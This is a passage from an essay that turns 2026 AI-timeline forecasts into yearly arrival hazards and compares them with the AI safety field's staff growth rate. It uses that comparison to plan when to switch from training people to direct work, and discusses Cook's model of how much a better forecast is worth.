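*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050.

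The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% of cases where it doesn't. Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and another 40% between then and 2100. The average hazard is about 2% a year in both periods, so these answers don't suggest that the hazard rises over the century. Individual experts may still expect it to rise, since medians can hide how each person's probabilities change over time.

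| Forecast | Event | Condition | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 38–92% until 2028 |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | As fast as technically feasible | 27% until 2030, then 14% until 2035 |
| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | None | 33% until August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | None | 11% until October 2032 |
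| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | None | 2% until 2100 |

The most credible range for growth in technical safety staff between 2022 and 2025 is 15–26% a year. The November forecast and the nearer Metaculus date imply hazards above that range, so for a planner who accepts either, lasting work should already have peaked. The stricter Metaculus question and the expert panel imply hazards below it, which favours more growth for now. Halstead's hazard starts just above the range and ends just below it, so a planner who used his forecast would hold back on growth until about 2030, then resume it if no Automated Coder had appeared.

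This comparison is approximate. Recruits from other fields raise measured growth above the rate in the rules, while time spent on direct work lowers it. Either error could change the advice for Halstead's forecast, but not for the November forecast or the expert panel, whose hazards are much further from the range.

### Conditions and deadlines

The AI Futures forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but a planner needs a hazard that accounts for the chance of one. Suppose a deliberate slowdown would rule out Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The average hazard until then would fall below 20% only if the overall chance of arrival were less than about 20%. To get below that level, a planner starting from the 35% end of the November range would need to think a slowdown at least 42% likely, and one starting from the 65% end would need to think it at least 69% likely. Someone who expects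 companies or governments to intervene could therefore accept the November forecast and still put growth first.

None of the five forecast events is the deadline. If the deadline always came one year after the forecast event, every peak would come one year later.

A year is a long time compared with the peaks the November forecast implies. But Lifland does not seem to expect a long gap. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi quotes him as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

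### How far to trust the nearest and furthest dates

Forecasts have moved quickly this year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Such changes shift the peak a lot because its formula squares the time until the median. At 20% growth, the peak for lasting work is 2.3 years away if the median is four years away, but less than two months away if the median is one year away.

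METR's report on Anthropic was the largest reason for the November change. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from the report.

Outsiders can't check the report properly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. Naam based his view that progress is slower on data from OpenAI and Google, partly because Anthropic had not published similarly detailed data. He also argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong over the messier work that researchers do most of the day. The two sides will struggle to settle their dispute until they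 can examine the same company.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. If he means 40%, the hazard for that year is about 51%, still well above the field's growth rate. A planner can therefore reject the central claim of the November forecast and get the same advice from the peak rule. The advice for the coming year would change only if the planner put the chance below about 18%.

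The late forecasts have a poor recent record. Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and readers who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

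Todd's comparison is a reason to move the expert panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Someone can underestimate progress over the next 18 months and still be right that the last steps to AGI will take decades. The panel's hazard would have to be about seven times higher to reach even the bottom of the field's growth range.

### Where the formula breaks down

The superforecasters in the same survey had a median of 2047, also assuming AGI arrives this century. If a planner treats that as an unconditional median, 21 years away, the straight-line formula puts the peak for lasting work 64 years from now, around 2090. People would switch to direct work after 59 years. By then, a field that started with 1,100 people and grew at 20% a year would have about 145 million members, and the chance that AI had still not arrived would be less than 1%.

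Growth has to slow long before that. If only 20,000 people are able and willing to do this work, the field reaches that number in less than 15 years. If there were ten times as many, reaching the limit would take only about 11 or 12 years more. For medians this late, the peak depends much more on the limit on growth than on the arrival forecast.

The peak rule still works if the growth rate r changes over time, because spending peaks when the rising hazard equals the falling growth rate. Suppose growth starts at 20% and falls by one percentage point a year. The next table shows the resulting peaks for lasting work, in years from now, alongside those from the fixed-growth formula.

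| Median arrival | Growth stays at 20% | Growth falls by one point a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| 21 | 64 | 15 |

If the field's growth slows, the peak moves by about six months when AI is near and by nearly half a century when it is far away. In the ten-year case, the peak also moves from well after the median arrival date to before it. A planner who expects AI soon can safely use today's growth rate, but one who expects it much later needs to estimate when growth will slow. The rate of slowing in this example is a guess, but almost any realistic slowdown would rule out a peak in 2090.

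The formula gives a more plausible result for money. With an 8% return and a median arrival forecast 21 years away, spending peaks after about 25 years, by which time an untouched fund would have grown to 7.6 times its present size. Investments have grown that much over similar periods, so the main doubt is whether the hazard rises linearly. If it stays near the 2% implied by the expert panel, spending from the fund never peaks.

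### What a better forecast is worth

With forecasts this far apart, a funder may want to pay for better ones before committing to a plan. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much that would help. He extended the model from his work with Corlouer to a funder who is unsure which of two forecasts is right. The short forecast had a median of 2027. The medium one, from Metaculus, had a median of 2039, with a quarter of its probability after 2060.

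For any credence in the short forecast, the model finds the best spending schedule under the combined forecast. Cook then supposed that the funder thinks harder and changes their credence. The gain from thinking is how much better the best schedule for the new credence does than the old schedule, with both judged by the new credence. The table gives the discounted chance of success in his medium-difficulty case for a funder who is certain of one forecast and plans for it.

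| Model | Plan made for | If the short forecast is right | If the medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (spending money) | Short | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| Main (spending money) | Medium | 17.8% | 17.2% |
| Alternate (using up capacity) | Short | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| Alternate (using up capacity) | Medium | 11.3% | 21.7% |

In the main model, learning the truth could raise the chance of success by about 35% for a funder who wrongly trusts the short forecast, and by about 20% for one who wrongly trusts the medium forecast. Spending too early is the worse mistake in both models, because the money or capacity is gone when the later date turns out to be right. The essay's opening summary gives the larger gain to switching from the medium forecast to the short one, but its worked examples and discussion agree with the table.

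Small changes in credence bring much less gain. Cook found little or no gain when credence changed by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it went from 40% to 60%. In the main model, with equal credence in the short and medium forecasts, the plan for the short forecast succeeds 17% of the time on average and the plan for the medium forecast 17.5%. Learning for certain which forecast was right would raise the average to 19.3%, less than two percentage points above the better plan.

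In general, when a schedule is close to the best one, moving a dollar earlier or later gains almost nothing, so halving a small error in the schedule removes about three-quarters of the loss it causes. However, Cook noticed that in parts of his main model, a slightly higher credence in the short forecast can push spending much earlier. The chance of success changes little because quite different schedules do almost equally well.

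The best use of a field's people can change even more sharply with the forecast. Suppose AI will arrive in either exactly one year or exactly 15, the field can grow at 20%, and success is proportional to direct work. As credence in the one-year date rises from about 83% to 87%, the best plan for the coming year switches from all training to all direct work. Yet at 80% credence, a field that wrongly chose direct work would lose only about 5% of its expected total direct work.

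That mistake loses little benefit only if success is proportional to the work done. If success rises with the square root of the work, the first results in the one-year case are worth much more than extra results in the 15-year case. A field with 80% credence in the one-year date would then get 37% less expected benefit from spending the year on training than from spending it on direct work. A year of direct work would beat a year of training once credence in the early date exceeded about 33%, and a mixture could do better than either.

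Cook's result also assumes that the funder is already following the best schedule for its current beliefs. A funder who spends far too little can gain a lot from a small increase. Cook thought the community was in this position in 2022, so he supported higher spending whichever forecast was right.

The result also doesn't cover people who change their minds by a large amount. The two medians in Cook's example were 12 years apart, while the dates in the 2026 forecasts run from 2027 to 2050. Someone who was almost sure of the later date in the summer and found the November evidence convincing has made a large change. People who are nearly certain about when AI will arrive have the most to gain from thinking harder about timelines, and in Cook's model this is especially true of those who are nearly certain it will arrive soon.
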